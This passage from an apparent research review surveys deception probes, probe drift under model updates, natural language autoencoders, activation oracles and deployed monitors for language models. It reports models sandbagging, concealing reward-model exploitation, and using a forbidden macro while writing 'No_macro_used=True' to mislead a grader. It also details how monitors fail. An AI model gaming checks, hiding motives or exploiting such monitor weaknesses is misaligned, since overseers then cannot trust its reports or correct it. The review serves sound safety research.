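To avoid using those labels, the researchers showed a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring training replies for each component. The model described how they differed and judged whether the component was likely to be useful elsewhere. The researchers kept the 19 components with the best ratings. The weights of every probe in this table come from the role-playing data.

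| Test data | All of the activation | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, written report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing from descriptions closed 78 percent of the gap on insider trading but only 25 percent on sandbagging. The components that the original probe relied on most did not transfer. This would be expected if the probe had learned shortcuts, but the experiment covers only one model and one training dataset.

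### Persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built their directions without using any deception dataset. They had a model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. For each character they averaged the activations over its answers to the same questions. If D is the mean for the deceptive characters and H the mean for the honest ones, then a reply with average activation z gets the score

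d = D − H, score = (z·d)/|d|

where |d| is the length of d. The score measures how far the reply's activation lies in the direction of the deceptive characters. Mahadik and Skapars also trained ordinary probes on just three numbers, the reply's positions along the characters' first three principal components. On two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, these probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on the full activation. They did slightly worse in some cases where the training and test data came from the same source.

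Al Zami and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3.3 70B. On the false denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench, the original persona direction had an AUROC of 0.148 at the layer the benchmark uses, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. All the deceptive characters had lied by controlling what they disclosed, while nearly all the lies in this test consisted of pretending not to know something.

The score improved when the researchers added characters who pretend not to know things, but only because the direction became sensitive to the words of a denial. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. When the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer," every persona direction at the model's middle layer scored within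 the range of random directions.

Al Zami and colleagues built a separate direction to detect what the model knows. They collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two of four models and narrowly on a third. The style of the questions may partly explain this result, because a classifier given only their text could tell the two sets apart 95 percent of the time.

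This suggests that checking for specific content, in this case whether the model knows the answer, can detect a lie better than looking for a general state of deceit. It works only if the overseer already knows which kind of lie to look for. Across the benchmark, combining the new direction with the persona direction ranked lies above honest replies more reliably than the standard kind of probe at the same depth on all four models, though both were close to chance on Qwen. With thresholds that flagged 1 percent of each dataset's honest replies, all six detectors tested caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

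### One state or several

These failures raise the possibility that language models have no single state of "deception" for a probe to find. Kumar's experiments count against a single direction, since probes restricted to one dimension had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while those with five or more recovered most of the signal. Natarajan and colleagues compared the outputs of their sixteen probes and found four groups. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies were closely correlated (0.85 on average). The probes for bluffing, concealment, impersonation and plain lies formed a looser group, and the probe for counterfeiting matched none of the others. Seven control probes, for behaviour such as joking or honest ignorance, formed the fourth group.

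The groups do not follow any obvious theory of deceit. For example, white lies are grouped with forgery rather than with plain lies, which are grouped with impersonation. The groups may partly reflect how the researchers worded the instructions, since each probe learns to detect its own instruction.

Different kinds of deception also appear to have something in common. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe for Llama on all but one of several datasets and tested it on the one left out. Its AUROC averaged about 0.92 across the held-out datasets, excluding false denials of knowledge, which was as good as the best persona direction. Narrow training data therefore partly explain the earlier failures, and training on mixed data recovers a signal that several kinds of lie share. That signal could still be something that often accompanies lying, such as pressure from the prompt or playing a part.

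"Deception" most plausibly names a group of partly overlapping states. Concealing a trade, getting answers wrong on purpose and pretending not to know something all mislead someone, but they require different knowledge and different plans. A model need not represent what they have in common, just as a brain need not have one pattern for everything unpleasant. If so, a probe with only two possible outputs has to detect a state that takes many forms, which removes much of the expected advantage of a coarse label.

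Deception probes for language models face a different obstacle from brain studies of lying. In the brain studies, a decoder of freely chosen lies barely beat chance on single messages, even within one game. For language models, Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each of their ten datasets and tested it on the rest, and nine of the ten AUROCs were at least 0.993. The activations contain plenty of information that separates the two classes within any one dataset, but researchers lack a way to tell which part of it concerns deceit.

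### From one model to another

Moving a probe to a different model is like testing a brain decoder on a new person. Decoders of affect lost only a few percentage points when tested on new people, because researchers can align brains by their anatomy. Two unrelated language models share no such anatomy.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probe transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one can run on the other without adjustment. On tasks about trivia questions, probes had an average AUROC of 0.966 on the model they were trained on and 0.480 on the other.

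To solve this, the paper describes each activation by its relation to the same model's activations for 300 reference inputs, called anchors. An input may resemble much the same anchors in both models. This method raised the average AUROC across models to 0.940. Tang and Huth similarly used shared stories and films to map one person's brain responses onto another's. In both cases the content was specific, so good transfer does not require an innate signal such as those in Byrnes's theory.

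Researchers studying deception have mostly reused the training method and built a new probe for each model. Von Klinski and colleagues' method achieved an AUROC above 0.90 on the character tests for all three models they tried. The persona method worked on three of the Liars' Bench models but failed on Qwen, even after Al Zami and colleagues wrote a second set of characters that Qwen played more convincingly.

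A probe is easier to reuse when the new model was built from the old one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which were trained only to predict text. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model built from the same base model. The reasoning model was made by distillation, which here means further training on text from a stronger model. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, a set in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

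In each successor, the direction from harmless to harmful requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest and 0.053 on prompts from another source, and it rose more often than it fell.

A calculation shows why such a rotation lowers performance so little. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the best probe's separation, d′. For the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. A rotation of 35 degrees would reduce d′ to 1.71, for an AUROC of 0.886. The old probe scored slightly higher, at 0.897, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the probe's output.

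### A harmful request is not a harmful model

A probe for harmful requests detects the topic of the request, or at best the user's aim, rather than the model's intent. Tsatsos's probes use the last eight tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and the prompts are labeled by whether a well-behaved model should refuse. The correct output is therefore the same whether the model goes on to refuse, comply or mislead the user. Such a probe may help catch dangerous users, but it provides no evidence that the model is trustworthy.

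Even the user's aim is hard to separate from the wording of the request. According to Tsatsos, *False Sense of Security* found that simple classifiers based on word counts matched probes for malicious requests, and that both failed on new data. Tsatsos's own probes outperformed the best text-only classifier on XSTest, with AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 compared with 0.728. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other researchers, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probe's advantage for the Llama model was only 0.03.

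At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. But they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of these prompts.

Tsatsos also tried a threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful requests in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic requests in OR-Bench. Harmful requests generally scored lower in OR-Bench, a difference that AUROC does not measure.

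### When the threshold moves

The same thing can happen when a developer updates a model but not its monitor. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful requests and set their thresholds to flag 1 percent of benign prompts. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to newer versions of the models, in 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In every comparison where this share at least doubled or halved, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058.

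A uniform shift in the scores alone can produce such a change. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1 percent of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and 15 percent of benign prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC do not change.

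False alarms at least doubled in 8 of the 9 comparisons in the first half of the experiment and in 2 of 9 in the second. In one other comparison they fell by half or more, so the monitor was flagging less than its developer intended. The two halves used different kinds of update and fed the prompts to the models in different formats, so it is unclear why the first half was so much worse. The developer can easily correct the false alarm rate by running a stored set of benign prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until it again flags 1 percent of them. In the first half, this restored the intended rate every time. It requires no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble what users send.

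### Further training and realignment

Some updates damage the ranking as well. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. When a model's weights were stored with less precision to save memory, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2 percent of cases. After fine-tuning with small sets of added weights, it fell by that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases.

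Across all the updates, probes for private information had a drop of 0.05 or more in 57 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for probes for harmful requests and 8 percent for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan's results for harmful requests are less encouraging than Tsatsos's, possibly because Duan tested six fixed layers, while Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best on the base model's training data. The drops Duan found were concentrated in particular combinations of probe and layer.

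Probes can go out of date even faster while a model is still in training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probe performance in small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The models still held the information but stored it differently. Duan reached the same conclusion, because probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance.

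If the information is still there, it should be possible to translate the new activations into the old format. Both Duan and Dingeto did this by running the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and finding a transformation that turns one set of activations into the other. Dingeto's has the form

h_old ≈ A h_new + c

where h_old and h_new are the two activations for the same text, A is a table of weights and c is a constant list of numbers. The old probe then reads the translated activation. The texts need no labels, because the only aim is to match the two versions of the model. Realignment restored the probes in all nine of Dingeto's cases and repaired all 111 of the damaged probes that Duan tried it on. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss in Dingeto's experiments, so the models had also stretched or mixed some of the directions.

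A realigned probe still needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim found that one common method of realignment preserved the AUROC, but the false-alarm rate was off its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases they tested. Realignment also preserves whatever the probe detected before, so a deception probe that was really responding to disobedience will still do so in the updated model.

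## Turning a language model's activations into text

A probe can only detect what its training data was labeled for, so an overseer has to know what to look for before building one. Verbalizers avoid this requirement by describing an activation in ordinary text, which may include something nobody thought to look for. Their descriptions usually get the general subject right but are much less reliable about particular facts, and the false parts read as smoothly as the true ones.

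### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that compresses a language model's activations into a passage of English.

Their method uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation, AR(z). Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

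L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The double bars mean length, so this is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The researchers first scale every activation to a length of 1.

The reconstructor learns to predict real activations from their descriptions through ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to produce those that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

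This loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, and some early attempts produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of short texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each text stopped. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries.

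They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L/V

V is the average squared error from guessing the average activation every time. If V is 0.50 and the autoencoder's average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. In practice, the FVE was 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

Editing a description can also change what the model does. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model started the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme, and its most common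 endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that a verbalizer can detect a specific word that the model is about to use, and that the model's plan depends on what the verbalizer detected.

### Themes and details

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text Claude had been reading. About 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent of claims that named a person or thing and 24 percent of claims about finer details. False claims usually fit the text's theme. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle the text never mentions.

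The autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models confabulate heavily too. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four of them in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of the claims in their descriptions. In an example from a Qwen model, the source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that someone's real name had just come up, but gave the name variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

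Even so, a language model that read only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. To see whether descriptions convey more than the topic, Lek and colleagues used pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a question about one text, such as who lent the book, and gave the reader either the matching description or the one for the other text. For three autoencoders that they trained themselves, the right answer was initially about two to three times as probable with the matching description as with the other one. Early in reinforcement learning, this ratio rose to between three and eleven. The descriptions therefore convey some detail beyond the topic, although most of their claims are unsupported.

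Better reconstruction does not necessarily reduce confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning. In Lek and colleagues' three autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner began training with deliberately false descriptions. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but a language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one.

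Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

### Changing one claim

An overseer may have to choose between two similar accounts of the same activation. Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor in an autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B can make this choice. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each account, and the account whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one was chosen. This procedure has an advantage over a human overseer, who can't compare an account with the activation directly.

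Denamganaï first compared each description with descriptions of activations from eight other conversations. Across 40 conversations, the right description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in each description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a statement about the user's legal question. Across 35 conversations, the original won only 60.2 percent of comparisons with these altered versions. The 95 percent confidence interval, 47 to 73 percent, includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

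Geometry explains why one false claim matters so little. Changing one token turned the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees on average, but the rebuilt activation was already 22 degrees away from the real one. The turn was almost at right angles to this existing error, so the two combine roughly as follows:

cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

Changing one fact in the description increased the error by only 0.06 degrees, to about 22.06. Using the description of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.8 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to the rewording than to the changed fact.

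However, Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 percent of the claims from a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted, so in many of Denamganaï's pairs both versions may have been false. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that reconstruction hardly depends on any single claim than that reconstruction cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. It also tests only claims about the conversation, which an overseer could check by reading the transcript, and not claims about what the model plans or intends.

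### Missing details and lost details

Dingeto audited a released verbalizer for the same model by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives. The quality of the reconstruction detectably depended on only 2.1 percent of them. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Dividing 2.1 percent by 0.28 gives a rough corrected estimate of 7.5 percent, which still leaves most specific claims with no measurable effect.

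A detail in the text can be wrong for two reasons. The activation may not contain it, in which case the verbalizer makes up something plausible, much as generative models do with brain scans. Dingeto calls this a storage gap. Or the activation may contain the detail but the verbalizer fails to convey it, which is a readout gap. A probe can help distinguish the two because it reads the activation without having to generate text.

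Probes recovered about 18 percent of the gist from one token's activation but only 6 percent of the specific facts, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. Averaging over tokens raised the gist score to about 50 percent, as expected for something that persists through a text. Dingeto concludes that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation. This is plausible because a language model can retrieve a name from an earlier token instead of copying it into every new activation.

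Reading a later layer helps only a little. For 316 facts that the verbalizer got wrong, Dingeto checked whether the true word was among the 50 that the model's output step ranked highest. It was for 0.6 percent of the facts at the layer the verbalizer reads and for 10 percent at a layer near the end. Some of the remaining facts may be present in a form that neither this method nor a linear probe can detect.

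Dingeto found readout gaps in a small model trained on invented stories, where the researcher knew every fact. Probes recovered some facts about a marketplace 55 to 72 percent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time. A better verbalizer could narrow this gap, but it could not supply facts that the activation lacks. Closing that storage gap would require reading other tokens or layers, or changing the model.

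Dingeto trained the small model Pythia-160M further, with a penalty that kept 64 chosen words decodable from its activations. A new verbalizer then named context words correctly 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without the penalty. A separate probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims about the chosen words above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but had no such advantage on other words. This lets researchers check a description, but only for content they selected in advance, which gives up much of the benefit of an open-ended readout.

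### Why false names can matter

Experiments posted on an AI research forum seem to contradict the idea that reconstruction depends on gist. The experimenter trained an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B and rewrote 400 of the autoencoder's descriptions in two ways. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations lowered the FVE by 0.22, while replacing the statements about topic and style lowered it by 0.07. With one of Anthropic's released autoencoders, the drops were 0.39 and 0.10. Yet about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in the Qwen3.6 descriptions were false.

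The forum experiment replaced all the specifics at once, whereas Dingeto and Denamganaï changed one claim at a time. A description may contain so many clues that no single one matters. In Denamganaï's experiments, about 62 tokens had to change to move the rebuilt activation as far as the reconstructor's usual error.

Names also indicate the general subject. In one of the forum examples, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment", which suggests a different subject as well as a different company. Even the wrong Korean king's name still indicates Korean history. Dingeto's tests on whole descriptions fit this explanation, since reconstruction still worked when the descriptions were reworded but not when they lost their content words.

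| Change to the whole description | Share of reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

More worryingly, the two copies may develop a private code, in which a false word helps only that particular reconstructor recover the activations. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of standard training on invented stories. For one story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the description put Mia in a market with a mirror, and changing either false word made the reconstruction worse. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer, the share of coded words it depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent.

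Paraphrasing is a weak test for this kind of code, because a faithful paraphrase or translation keeps the false names and would preserve any code in the choice of names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording descriptions, or translating them into French, did little harm to reconstruction, and Denamganaï found the same for rewording. Swapping descriptions between models gives better evidence that much of the information is public. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin found that one model's reconstructor could use another model's descriptions, although the drop in performance was equivalent to losing 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning.

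Replacing every false name with another that fits the theme equally well, while changing as many words as the topic and style edits did, would be a direct way to reconcile the results. If reconstruction still worked, the names were mostly conveying gist. If only the original reconstructor failed, the names were a code specific to that reconstructor. If independently trained reconstructors failed too, the names would contain more specific information in a distorted form. "Ellzell" could be an example, since it shares its last four letters with the true name, Grizzell.

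Good reconstruction does not seem to require false details. In the forum experiments, adding a reward for names and numbers that occurred in the text raised their share from 12 to 42 percent, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. But this reward favours repeating the text, so it may not make claims about unspoken thoughts more accurate.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. When activations have a length of 1, the lowest average error the reconstructor can achieve from a description is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out two directions, but the average of the other two is still zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for a useful description. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor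 a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise, which is easier if it knows the activation points east or west. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in confabulation.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The remark about a "constructed scenario" in Claude's blackmail test came from a natural language autoencoder. The transcript can't confirm the remark, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such remarks become more common when there are more signs of a test.

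Researchers took transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 from 16 safety and ability tests and turned the activations at 50 random tokens in each into text descriptions. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in at least one of its 50 descriptions. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 percent of descriptions would flag about 39 percent of transcripts if its errors were independent, so false alarms are a serious concern. The grading model flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

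When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests, the rate of test awareness fell or stayed the same on every test, though some of the differences were within the noise. Steering Claude towards the idea of a test raised the rate on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. The rewriting is better evidence, because steering adds the idea directly to the activations, where a verbalizer could detect it even if the model had formed no belief. But even the rewriting does not fully separate "I am being tested" from "this looks like a benchmark question". The grader tried to separate the two, but it counted some descriptions as showing awareness when they mentioned only that a task matched the format of a known benchmark.

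A description that doesn't mention testing is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test. On the blackmail test, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected this suspicion. The 50 tokens were usually outside the passage where Claude wrote this, and even descriptions of tokens right next to that passage did not mention a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might also detect test awareness, but only if someone had thought to train one. Other findings were harder to anticipate. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro, a type of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about one.

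In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue in the user's message. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They could then confirm the cause without relying on the autoencoder.

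### A hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's replies during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal this.

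An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover why the model behaved oddly. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just list the model's habits.

The researchers compared the natural language autoencoder with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits each activation into a weighted sum of a few features from a large fixed set. People or language models work out what a feature means by examining the texts that activate it most. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent could find a feature for chocolate in recipes, but it found none for the idea of exploiting reward models. With the natural language autoencoder, it found descriptions that linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases", so it could identify the motive without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably improve the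 agent's success rate in any set-up.

The natural language autoencoder revealed the motive behind the habits but did not help the agent find significantly more of them. This fits the general pattern that themes are easier to read than details. The result is also better evidence about intent than most deception probes provide, because the model's motive came from training rather than from an instruction in the prompt.

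However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the fictional study. It might have decoded only a chocolate recipe from the activation and generated the motive from what it had learned in training. That may not matter to an auditor looking for a lead, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained. One check would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary version of Claude writing the same recipe, and see whether it still mentions reward models.

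The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, it found the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no advantage.

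### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about activations. Anthropic describes training oracles on three kinds of task. In the first, the oracle is given activations from a conversation in which a model was told, for example, to act like a pirate, and it answers questions about how the model will behave. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether the sentiment is positive. In the third, it uses a token's activation to predict the words just before or after that token. Oracles improved with more data and more varied tasks.

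The best-known test uses a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle receives activations from this model, along with the question "What is the secret word?" It was trained only on activations from the original model, before that model was trained to hide a word. Even so, oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four tests of hidden knowledge or misalignment.

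These results show that a verbalizer can recover specific content, such as a secret word, when the model's training has made it prominent. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that four oracles were right on 17 to 65 percent of samples. Every oracle did better when it scored a list of 20 candidate words instead of writing freely, even though the activations were the same, and the largest gain more than doubled accuracy. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had taken probability away from the right answer. Part of the difficulty of decoding specific content can therefore come from the form of the answer rather than from the recording.

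### Oracles that restate the text

An oracle can also answer by reconstructing the text around a token and inferring the answer from it, as anyone with the transcript could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls this text inversion and tests released oracles for Qwen3 on three tasks where text inversion cannot help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it, they gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem. In the second task, the model had changed its answer to suit the user's preference but justified the change without mentioning the user, and the oracles could not reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning without flattery. They also failed to identify what confused the model about a puzzle with a missing fact.

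An oracle's answers can also come from its own training rather than from the activation. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the answers mostly reflected that training. A simple control is to ask the same question without supplying an activation.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that the failure to detect flattery was largely due to the oracle's threshold for answering "yes". The oracle tended to answer "no" to every question, so its accuracy was 50 percent on their version of the task. But it assigned a higher probability to "yes" when the model was flattering the user, with an AUROC of 0.83. On another task, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Supplying activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one raised its average score from 1.26 to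 2.10 out of 5. The original Qwen3 model scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

Bauer and colleagues also trained new oracles on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. The new oracles' answers were less vague, but the researchers call the gain in ability marginal and report that the oracles still confabulate often.

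An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help identify correct answers. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles reported 100 percent confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree works better. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 47 percent of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94 percent were right, but only 19 percent of cases met this threshold.

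Checking whether answers agree cannot reveal what an oracle has learned not to report. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were already hiding a word. In the clearest case, these oracles named the word only 35 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94 percent for one trained on the original model. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles trained on the word-hiding models, so the information had reached them but often did not appear in their answers.

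## Monitors that run on deployed AI systems

A natural language autoencoder can generate several hundred tokens to describe a single activation, so running one on every token of every conversation would take far more compute than generating the conversations. Google and Anthropic instead monitor live traffic with probes, which add almost no compute. These probes are mostly used to detect users who want help with a crime, rather than models with bad aims.

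### One bad conversation in 10,000

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves serious misuse, and a probe catches 95 percent of the bad conversations but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, its AUROC is above 0.997. A million conversations include 100 bad ones and 999,900 harmless ones, so the probe raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, which means fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real.

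A second check changes this more than a slightly better probe would, because each check multiplies the odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of bad conversations flagged ÷ share of harmless ones flagged)

Before the probe runs, the odds that a conversation is bad are 1 to 9,999. A flag from the probe multiplies those odds by 95, to about 1 to 105. Suppose a language model then reads each flagged conversation and confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones. Its confirmation multiplies the odds by 90, to about 90 to 105, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms are real.

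| Checks | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then a second check that confirms 1% of false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Probe, then a second check that confirms 10% of false alarms | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |

The last row is probably more realistic. Harmless conversations that the probe flags tend to look suspicious, so the second check is more likely to flag them than an average harmless conversation. The second check also misses some of the bad conversations that the probe caught, and it can't catch the five that the probe missed. But it runs on only about 10,000 conversations instead of a million, so a developer can use a much more careful check.

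### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. High stakes are a property of the situation and don't imply that the user or the model is doing anything wrong. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the probes used activations from one of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. On six test sets from other sources, including medical records and requests to AI agents, the mean AUROC was above 0.91.

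Medium-sized language-model monitors scored about the same but needed roughly a million times as much computation. The saving comes from reusing activations that Llama has already computed to answer the user, so only whoever runs the model can benefit from it.

The AUROC makes the probes look more useful than they would be on their own. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. High-stakes conversations are probably much more common than serious misuse, which raises the share of alarms that are correct. About 69 percent of such a probe's alarms would be correct if one conversation in 20 were high-stakes, but only about 0.4 percent would be if one in 10,000 were.

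Some of the errors came from single words. The best probe flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". The probe could also miss prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although human labellers mostly agreed with its labels.

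Probes and language models made different mistakes, so combining them helped. The researchers had a language model score the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. When a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters read 40 percent of the conversations, the combination did as well as that model did alone when it read all of them.

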